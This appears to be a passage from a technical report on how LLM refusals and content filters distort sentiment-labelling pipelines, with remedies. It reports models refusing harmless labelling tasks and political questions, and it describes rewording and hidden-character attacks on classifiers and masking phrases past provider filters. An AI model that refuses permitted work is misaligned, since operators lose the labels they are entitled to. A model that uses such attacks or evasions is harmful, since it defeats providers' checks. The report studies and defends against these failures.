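The last two rows are the lowest and highest shares consistent with the company's labels. The share is 27.8% if none of the refused posts is negative and 36.8% if all of them are. In general, with *N* posts, *K* of them labelled negative and *M* missing labels, the true share lies between *K*/*N* and (*K* + *M*)/*N*. The gap between these bounds is *M*/*N*, the share of missing labels, which is 9 percentage points here.

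*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) describes such bounds as the limit of what can be learned from the observed data. Choosing a figure inside them requires an assumption about the missing posts. Dropping the refusals also requires one, that the refused posts are negative as often as the labelled ones. That assumption is badly wrong in this example, where the true negative share is 80% among refused posts and 30.5% among labelled ones.

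The distortion can be worse when the company measures change over time. Suppose that only 100 of the previous week's 10,000 posts contained the phrase, and that those posts had the same rates of negative sentiment and refusal. The true negative share would have risen from 30.5% to 35%. If the software drops refusals, the measured share rises by only half a percentage point. If it records them as neutral, the measured share falls from 29.8% to 27.8%, and the company wrongly concludes that opinion of the policy improved.

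A company that knows which posts contain the phrase could try to correct the total by weighting, which assumes that the 900 refused posts resemble the 100 labelled ones with the same phrase. Here weighting gives exactly 35%, but only because the model refused sensitive posts regardless of sentiment. If it had refused negative posts more often, so that only half of the 100 labelled posts were negative, the corrected share would be 32%.

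The voter study is an example of this problem. Haiku labelled 50.5% of the voters and was right about 89.3% of those, so only 45.1% of all the voters received a correct label. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, and Haiku's labels overstated that gap by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues could separate the causes because they knew every voter's self-reported race. Wrong labels accounted for 1.6 years of the error, and missing labels accounted for the other 4.4. Weighting by race could not have corrected the error from missing labels, because whether Haiku labelled a voter depended on the voter's age, even within each racial group.

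Filling in missing labels can improve one result and worsen another. When Pipal and colleagues replaced the missing labels with ones from an older tool that never refuses, the error in the age gap almost disappeared. But the combined labels understated the difference in party registration between White and Black voters more than Haiku's labels alone did, because the older tool mislabelled some of the voters it added.

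Reading a sample of the lost posts is more dependable and takes an afternoon. If the company draws 100 of the 900 refused posts at random and people find 80 of them negative, the true rate among all 900 is probably between 71% and 87%. The negative share of all 10,000 posts then lies between about 34.2% and 35.6%, a range of about 1.4 percentage points instead of 9.

All of this assumes that the company knows which labels are missing. If the software stores refusals as "neutral", the logs won't show them, and an insertion test may be the only way to estimate their number. If 1,000 posts contain the phrase, an excess failure rate of 2 percentage points has an expected loss of about 20 labels, which would hardly affect the total, while a failure rate of 90% would cause a serious loss. Because failure rates can differ this widely between subjects, the estimate for each subject should use its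 own rate.

### Wrong labels that cancel out

The bounds are also valid only if the labels in the database are right. Wrong labels are harder to find than missing ones, and the total can look correct even when many labels are wrong. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open-weight models label tweets for hate speech, sentiment and other qualities. In the hate-speech test, human labelers marked 43.0% of the 500 tweets as hateful, and a model called Zephyr marked exactly the same share.

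This was a coincidence. Zephyr missed 31.6% of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the 285 others. Each error affected about 68 tweets, so the two cancelled out in the total. A company that checked only the total would have trusted a model that mislabelled more than a quarter of the tweets. The same model could give a very wrong total for a set with a different mix of hateful and other tweets, because the errors would no longer cancel out.

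Errors did not cancel out in a test on 280 tweets about abortion. Of these, 67.5% opposed abortion, but Zephyr labeled 27.9% as opposed and the other two models 43.9% each. All three used the label "none" too often. An instruction that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's figure further, to 37.1%. Kotte suggests that training makes models avoid strong political labels, though the study didn't isolate the cause and tested only one subject. As with the Bengali posts in *MultiSoc-4D*, a neutral label may sometimes mean that the model failed to give an answer.

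Running the same model again, or running several models, can measure how consistent a pipeline is, but checking whether it is right requires outside information, such as human labels. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if models can share errors in an unknown way, repeated answers alone reveal nothing about the true proportion of each label. For example, ten models could all label 40% of posts negative because they misread the same sarcastic posts.

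Small errors can also change the conclusion of a comparison. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. The conclusions were wrong in about 31% of cases with the best models and in half with the smallest. The wrong conclusions more often missed a real difference than reported a false one.

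These rates depend on what counts as a wrong conclusion. A few changed labels can move a *p*-value from just below 0.05 to above it, and Baumann and colleagues found error rates of nearly 70% close to that threshold. A company that asks whether most customers are angry faces much less risk of error than one that asks whether anger rose by a point since last week.

Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. Yet someone choosing among the tested models and a handful of paraphrased prompts could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. An ordinary change of wording has little effect on average, but a person who tries many combinations can keep the one that gives the desired answer. An operator should therefore choose the model, template and phrases before running an insertion test, and report every phrase tested.

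Baumann and colleagues found that human labels gave the best protection against false positives. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. The corrections they tested reduced false positives but caused many more real differences to go undetected.

Kotte recommends checking a model on 50 to 100 human-labelled texts before using it on a large collection, and counting the errors in each direction. A sample of this size is enough to reveal errors as large as those on abortion, but not a failure rate of a few per cent. A random 100 of the company's 10,000 posts would include only about ten with the sensitive phrase, so it would be better to draw 50 with the phrase and 50 without, and to weight the results when estimating the total.

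## Ways to keep a pipeline working

An operator can reduce these failures by changing the software that handles the model's replies, the text sent to the model, the service or the model itself. Software changes are worth trying first because they take little work and help whatever the cause. Researchers have tested only a few remedies on political text, mainly replacing names and training a model further on the task, and most of the others are based on engineering judgement.

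### Handling failures in the software

The most useful change is probably to record "no label" as its own status in the database, separate from "neutral". This requires one extra column, and without it the operator can't calculate how much the missing labels might distort the total.

The parser should lowercase each reply, remove spaces and any final full stop, and accept the reply only if the result is exactly one permitted word. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* applied a similar principle to edited social-media posts. It used a judge model to check whether each reply could itself be a post, and counted those that could as valid even if they moralised. A sentiment pipeline doesn't need a judge model, because it can compare the reply with a list of three words.

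Some services can force a model to choose from a fixed list of words, which prevents most parse failures but can also hide refusals. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that when a model refuses a harmless query, its candidates for the next word still include words that would not begin a refusal. A forced choice would therefore produce a label even when the model was about to refuse. There is little reason to assume such a label is as accurate as one the model gives freely, so the operator should check a sample by hand.

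Each text should have its own request in a new conversation, so that one sensitive phrase cannot affect other texts. This means sending the template every time. With a 50-token template and 100-token reviews, 20 separate requests use 3,000 input tokens, compared with 2,050 for one request containing all 20 reviews. An operator could send the reviews together and resend them separately only when the request fails. If 18% of the combined requests fail, as in the earlier example, this uses an average of 2,590 tokens. That saves few tokens, and a phrase in one review could still change the label of another without causing an error.

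Retries help with temporary faults but rarely with input blocks. Refusals are less consistent than blocks, so a second attempt sometimes succeeds, but a text that has just caused a refusal is more likely than most to cause another. Sending the text to a different model is usually a better use of money than retrying.

The second model should come from a different developer and run on a different service. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, so another model from the same developer may not help. Claude and GPT-4o completed the task of judging moderated replies when Gemini blocked every attempt. However, using a second provider sends customers' texts to another company, which a contract or privacy law may forbid.

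This pseudocode combines these rules:

```
for each text in batch:
    result = NO_LABEL
    for each model in [main_model, backup_model]:
        reply = send(model, template, text)    # one text, new conversation
        if reply is a temporary fault:
            pause and resend, at most twice
        kind = classify(reply)
        log(text.id, model, kind, error code, finish reason)
        if kind is VALID:
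            result = the label in reply
            break
    store(text.id, result, model)
    if result is NO_LABEL:
        add text to the queue for human labelling
    if failures in the last 500 texts exceed 5%:
        alert the operator

classify(reply):
    error code or finish reason that marks a filter -> BLOCK
    any other error or exception                    -> FAULT
    finish reason that marks a refusal              -> REFUSAL
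    exactly one permitted label                     -> VALID
    refusal phrase at the start of the reply        -> REFUSAL
    anything else, including empty text             -> PARSE_FAILURE
```

The software checks the finish reason before it looks for a label, because a reply cut off by a filter may still contain a permitted word. It also stores which model produced each label, so the operator can later check whether the two models label differently. The alert threshold of 5% is an example. A sudden rise in failures may result from a sensitive event in the news or an unpaid bill.

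Searching for a refusal phrase only at the start of a reply reduces false alarms. In the companion test described earlier, Kashif and colleagues hand-checked 67 replies that their search had flagged. All 54 replies that began with the phrase were refusals. The other 13 contained it later, and four of those were real answers. Searching only the start would have avoided all four false alarms but missed nine refusals. In this pipeline, those nine would count as parse failures and still reach the second model, so missing them would affect only the diagnosis.

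The queue for human review is usually manageable. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 reviews contain a sensitive phrase, the main model fails on 900 of them, and the second model fails on a tenth of those. That leaves 90 reviews, or about 45 minutes of reading at 30 seconds each. If both models fail on the same subject, the queue could be ten times as long.

### Marking the text as data

The prompt template can put the review between clear markers and tell the model that the marked text is a quotation to label and contains no request to answer. It can also name the task and the three permitted replies. This adds a few words to each request and might prevent errors like the one in which Llama treated a phrase about hiring disabled people as an instruction.

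There is little evidence that such wording helps, and none of it comes from sentiment tasks with political phrases. Explaining the purpose does not guarantee that a model will comply, since models in the study of firearm violence refused requests that came openly from researchers. Markers also do not stop an external keyword filter from blocking the text.

Leaving out general instructions about safety and fairness probably helps. Qi and colleagues' method for reducing refusals uses a strict safety prompt to make refusal more likely, and an operator who copies such a prompt from a chatbot could cause refusals by accident. When Kotte added an instruction stressing safety and fairness to the prompt for labelling tweets about abortion, Mistral undercounted opposition even more.

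An operator could also allow a fourth reply, such as "cannot label", so that the pipeline can read a refusal. The model may use it too often, however. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Unknown" for 29% of names when researchers asked it to infer voters' race. Sentiment is an easier task, but the fourth option still needs testing on ordinary reviews before use.

### Masking names and phrases

Masking replaces a sensitive name or phrase with a neutral placeholder before the text is sent to the model. The politician-name study offers some evidence for it. Models labelled sentences more consistently, and usually a little more accurately, when fictional names replaced real ones. The study did not measure whether this prevented refusals. A keyword filter can't match a masked phrase, but a model may still recognise the subject from the rest of the text.

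Masking a sensitive phrase with a placeholder is safe when the phrase is incidental. If a customer writes that they bought a kettle "on the anniversary of [EVENT]", their complaints about a broken lid and unanswered emails still make the review negative. But masking removes the sentiment when the phrase itself carries the opinion. Without the name, "The store manager is another [PERSON]" could be a compliment or a serious insult.

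A more descriptive placeholder keeps more of the meaning but adds the operator's judgement. Replacing a leader's name with "a politician" removes any insult the name carried, while "a dictator" may add one the customer didn't intend. Placeholders can also hide attitudes to a banned party that a company wants to measure. "[PARTY] ruined this city" is still clearly negative, but a post that uses the party's name as a term of abuse no longer is once the name is replaced.

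A simple check on masking politically sensitive phrases is to have people label a few hundred texts with and without the mask. If their labels change, the mask has removed part of what the pipeline is supposed to measure. A fixed list of phrases to mask will miss nicknames, misspellings and coded references.

A pipeline can mask only the texts that have already failed, so the others keep their full meaning. But it then treats sensitive texts differently from the rest, and the masking may cause some of the apparent difference in opinion between the two groups.

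Some providers may regard masking as an attempt to evade their filters. Alibaba Cloud suggests changing blocked input, but an operator should check the provider's terms before automating this. Disguising a forbidden phrase so that the model can still read it is harder to defend than removing it, and could lead the provider to close the operator's account.

### Choosing the service and its filter settings

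Models and hosts differ so much that switching the model or the host may solve the problem. QwQ-32B, for example, was much stricter on its developer's chat site than as a downloaded copy. No published ranking covers political phrases in sentiment tasks, so an operator has to compare candidates with an insertion test on its own texts.

Some services let customers adjust the filter. Alibaba Cloud offers an optional moderation service, Guardrails, which sorts suspected violations into categories and gives each one a confidence score from 0 to 100. Six categories concern politics, including political figures, political entities and sensitive political content. Customers can turn most categories on or off, and changes take effect within about five minutes.

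The exceptions are the categories Alibaba Cloud calls "red-line," which users can't turn off. Its guide doesn't list them, but it gives politics, along with pornography and violence, as an example of a baseline violation, so some political categories may be among them. A retailer might be able to allow mentions of political figures, for instance, but not of the events that cause the most trouble.

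Guardrails also lets customers view moderation results and see which kinds of violation are most frequent. This could help explain blocks, because the error message doesn't include the category. The service charges for at least 1,000 tokens per check. If it checks both the input and the output, 100,000 short reviews would be billed as 200 million tokens, although the reviews, templates and labels together contain about 15 million. Combining reviews in one request would lower the bill, but a single block would then affect every review in that request.

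Google's models also come with different filter settings. But loosening a filter doesn't affect refusals the model learned in training, which is why the developer on Apple's forum still got refusals after turning off the guardrails.

Running an open-weight model on the operator's own machines removes the service's filter. It also keeps customers' texts in-house and prevents the provider from changing the model without notice. But the model's trained refusals remain, as they did in CrowdStrike's downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1. The operator also has to buy and maintain hardware, which may not be worthwhile for a few thousand reviews a month.

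The choice of service needs periodic review because a service's behaviour can change. Dai and colleagues found that content-policy refusals increased markedly when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. GPT-5 declined to repeat the Wikipedia page "Tech bro", which has a section on political influence and support for Trump. Other refusals in the study cited possible defamation, copyright violations or classified information. Refusals on such grounds could affect a pipeline that processes many news stories about accusations against politicians.

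### Training the model to refuse less

An operator with access to a model's weights can change the model itself. The steering method described earlier halved Llama's refusals of sentiment tasks without further training. Training is more work, but it doesn't slow down each reply and may generalise better.

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains about 16,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in 44 safety categories. To make them, the researchers had one model extract people, places, objects and ideas from harmful prompts. A second model used these to write a harmless prompt that might provoke a refusal, and a third judged whether it was unsafe. They kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test pool refused it and a final check found it harmless. Human annotators then helped select 1,100 prompts as a test set.

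Each training answer separates the safe and unsafe meanings of the prompt, responds to the safe one, warns about the unsafe one, and then ends with a summary that urges caution.

The researchers trained several models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from FalseReject, and compared them with models trained only on general examples. The table's first two columns give the share of harmless prompts that got a full or partial answer. The third gives the share of harmful prompts that the model refused or answered safely, and the last gives accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

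| Model and training data | FalseReject test | OR-Bench, hard subset | Harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general only | 57.4% | 44.6% | 94.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, with FalseReject | 98.8% | 64.7% | 95.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general only | 65.5% | 53.3% | 91.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with FalseReject | 99.2% | 77.5% | 94.7% | 68.6% |

Over-refusal fell without any loss of general knowledge or of safety on this test. The OR-Bench results are a better guide to what an operator could expect, because the FalseReject test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts. Llama gained 20 percentage points on OR-Bench, about half its gain on FalseReject's own test.

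The scoring makes this kind of training look better than it is, though, because it counts a partial answer that mentions safety concerns as a success for both harmless and harmful prompts. A model that hedged about everything could score 100% on both, and the training answers teach this style. In a sentiment pipeline, an answer that discussed safe and unsafe meanings would cause a parse failure. Most of the training data is ordinary and the template asks for one word, which may prevent the problem, but the study did not test labelling tasks.

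The researchers also started from base models, which had not been through safety training. An operator would more likely start from a finished chat model, and the same examples might have less effect on refusals the developer has already trained in.

DeepSeek-R1's behavior is another reason to doubt that the results apply to political phrases. R1 complied with 87.5% of the FalseReject test prompts, the highest rate among the reasoning models tested, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half. Yet R1 also refused or evaded thousands of questions about China. This fits the view of Yadav and colleagues, who treat political censorship as a kind of refusal with its own motives. Because a model can be very willing to discuss dangerous-sounding subjects and still avoid political ones, training it on dangerous-sounding prompts may do little to reduce political refusals.

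More recent research has tried to reduce over-refusal without weakening proper refusals. Qi and colleagues' method compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without an extreme safety prompt to find the words that lead to a refusal. As the model writes, the method makes those words more or less likely depending on the query. On average over five datasets, refusals of harmless queries fell by 10.35% and refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%. The method needs no training, but it needs access to the word probabilities, and comparing two prompts adds computing time.

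*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds a stage before safety training that teaches a model to distinguish harmful prompts from those that only look harmful. This is an option for developers, since an operator usually receives a model after its safety training. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), existing methods reveal little about why models trained on correct safety labels still reject harmless queries, which makes it hard to predict where a method will fail.

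The approach in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) may be the most promising for political phrases. In its experiments, models refused harmless queries more often when the queries were closer in meaning to cues the models had learned to associate with refusal. Training on harmless examples chosen to match those cues substantially reduced over-refusal while keeping strong defences against jailbreak prompts. The exact gains are uncertain because the study used GPT-4o to find the cues and keyword searches to count refusals.

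An operator could adapt this idea by training a model on correctly labeled reviews that mention sensitive subjects. The conflict-report study provides some support, because loaded phrases hardly ever changed the answers of the two models that were further trained on similar reports. However, that study measured label changes, not refusals, so it is unclear whether the same training would stop refusals.

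### A small classifier as a fallback

A small dedicated classifier could label the texts that both language models refuse. One well-studied example is FinBERT, which was trained on financial text. It has 110 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for FinGPT, a language model adapted to financial sentiment (*Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models*, 2026).

FinBERT converts a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, *e*, and calculates a score for each label *i*:

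*s*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ · *e* + *b*ᵢ

Training sets the weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *b*ᵢ, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Some label always has the highest score, so the classifier cannot refuse. It will also label an empty line or an error message, so the software must send it the original review, not the failed reply.

Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run. *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026) puts FinBERT's processing time at about 50 milliseconds per document on a modest graphics processor, so 900 refused posts would take 45 seconds. It cites studies in which GPT-4 was more accurate but cost 300 to 500 times as much per document. Language model prices have fallen since, and a fallback handles few texts, so a stronger argument than cost for using a small classifier is that it cannot refuse.

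Its weakness is sensitivity to wording. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used GPT-4o to reword financial sentences without changing their meaning. tommijohnsen reviews the results of the version published in 2026 in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*. GPT-4o wrote 25 paraphrases of each sentence, and the researchers looked for ones that GPT-4o rated as very similar to the original but the classifier rated as very different. GPT-4o then checked that the sentiment was the same, and the researchers tested up to three paraphrases per sentence.

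On the main dataset, Financial PhraseBank, FinBERT's label changed for 30% of the attacked sentences and FinGPT's for 22%. FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0%. Its label changed for about half of the sentences in two other datasets, one of them made up of financial tweets.

Ordinary customers would cause far fewer errors than the attack, which picks the paraphrases most likely to fool the classifier. The original accuracy of 97.2% is also inflated, since FinBERT was trained on that dataset. Leippold and Turetken call the attack "white-box", meaning it uses the classifier's internals, although tommijohnsen calls it black-box. Needing the internals would give little protection in practice, because anyone can download FinBERT and prepare an attack on their own copy.

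FinBERT made errors because it depended on words such as "rose" and "fell". It often missed an increase when the sentence gave only the two figures. It also labelled a falling loss as negative, and treated a forecast that sales would "fall between" two amounts as bad news. A classifier with this weakness might label a positive kettle review as negative because it mentions a massacre, though none of these experiments inserted political phrases.

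Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used the same attack to predict which sentences are fragile. They calculated

*Z* = γ / √Σ

where γ is the distance between the sentence and the point at which its label would change, and Σ measures how strongly small changes of wording move the sentence towards that point. A low *Z* means that a paraphrase can easily flip the label. On 185 sentences, *Z* ranked a sentence that flipped as more fragile than one that didn't about 91% of the time.

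An operator could send the most fragile labels to a person for review. Calculating fragility in full requires access to the classifier's internals and a set of paraphrases for each text. The gap between the classifier's two highest scores is a much simpler substitute, but the study doesn't establish how well it would work alone.

A fallback also doesn't protect against a deliberate attack. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 93.4% success rate for another rewording attack on financial models such as FinBERT. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026) altered headlines with lookalike letters and hidden text that a human reader wouldn't notice. These edits could mislead both FinBERT and general-purpose models. Standardising characters and removing hidden text before labelling would be a sensible precaution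 for any pipeline.

Leippold and Turetken suggest defences such as training the classifier on paraphrases it misclassified and combining several different models. For a retailer, a more basic step is to use a classifier trained on product reviews, since FinBERT was trained on financial news and may misclassify complaints about kettles.

Even a mediocre fallback classifier can make the measured negative share more accurate, provided its errors don't lean too heavily in one direction. In the earlier example, the model refused 900 posts, of which 720 were negative, and dropping them lowered the measured share from 35% to 30.5%. Suppose a fallback recognises 80% of the negative posts and wrongly marks 10% of the other 180 as negative. It adds 594 negative labels, which raises the measured share to 33.7%. If it recognises only 40% of the negative posts, with the same error rate on the others,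 the share is 30.9%, only slightly better than dropping them. The operator can check the fallback's accuracy by having people label about 100 of the refused posts and comparing their labels with the fallback's.
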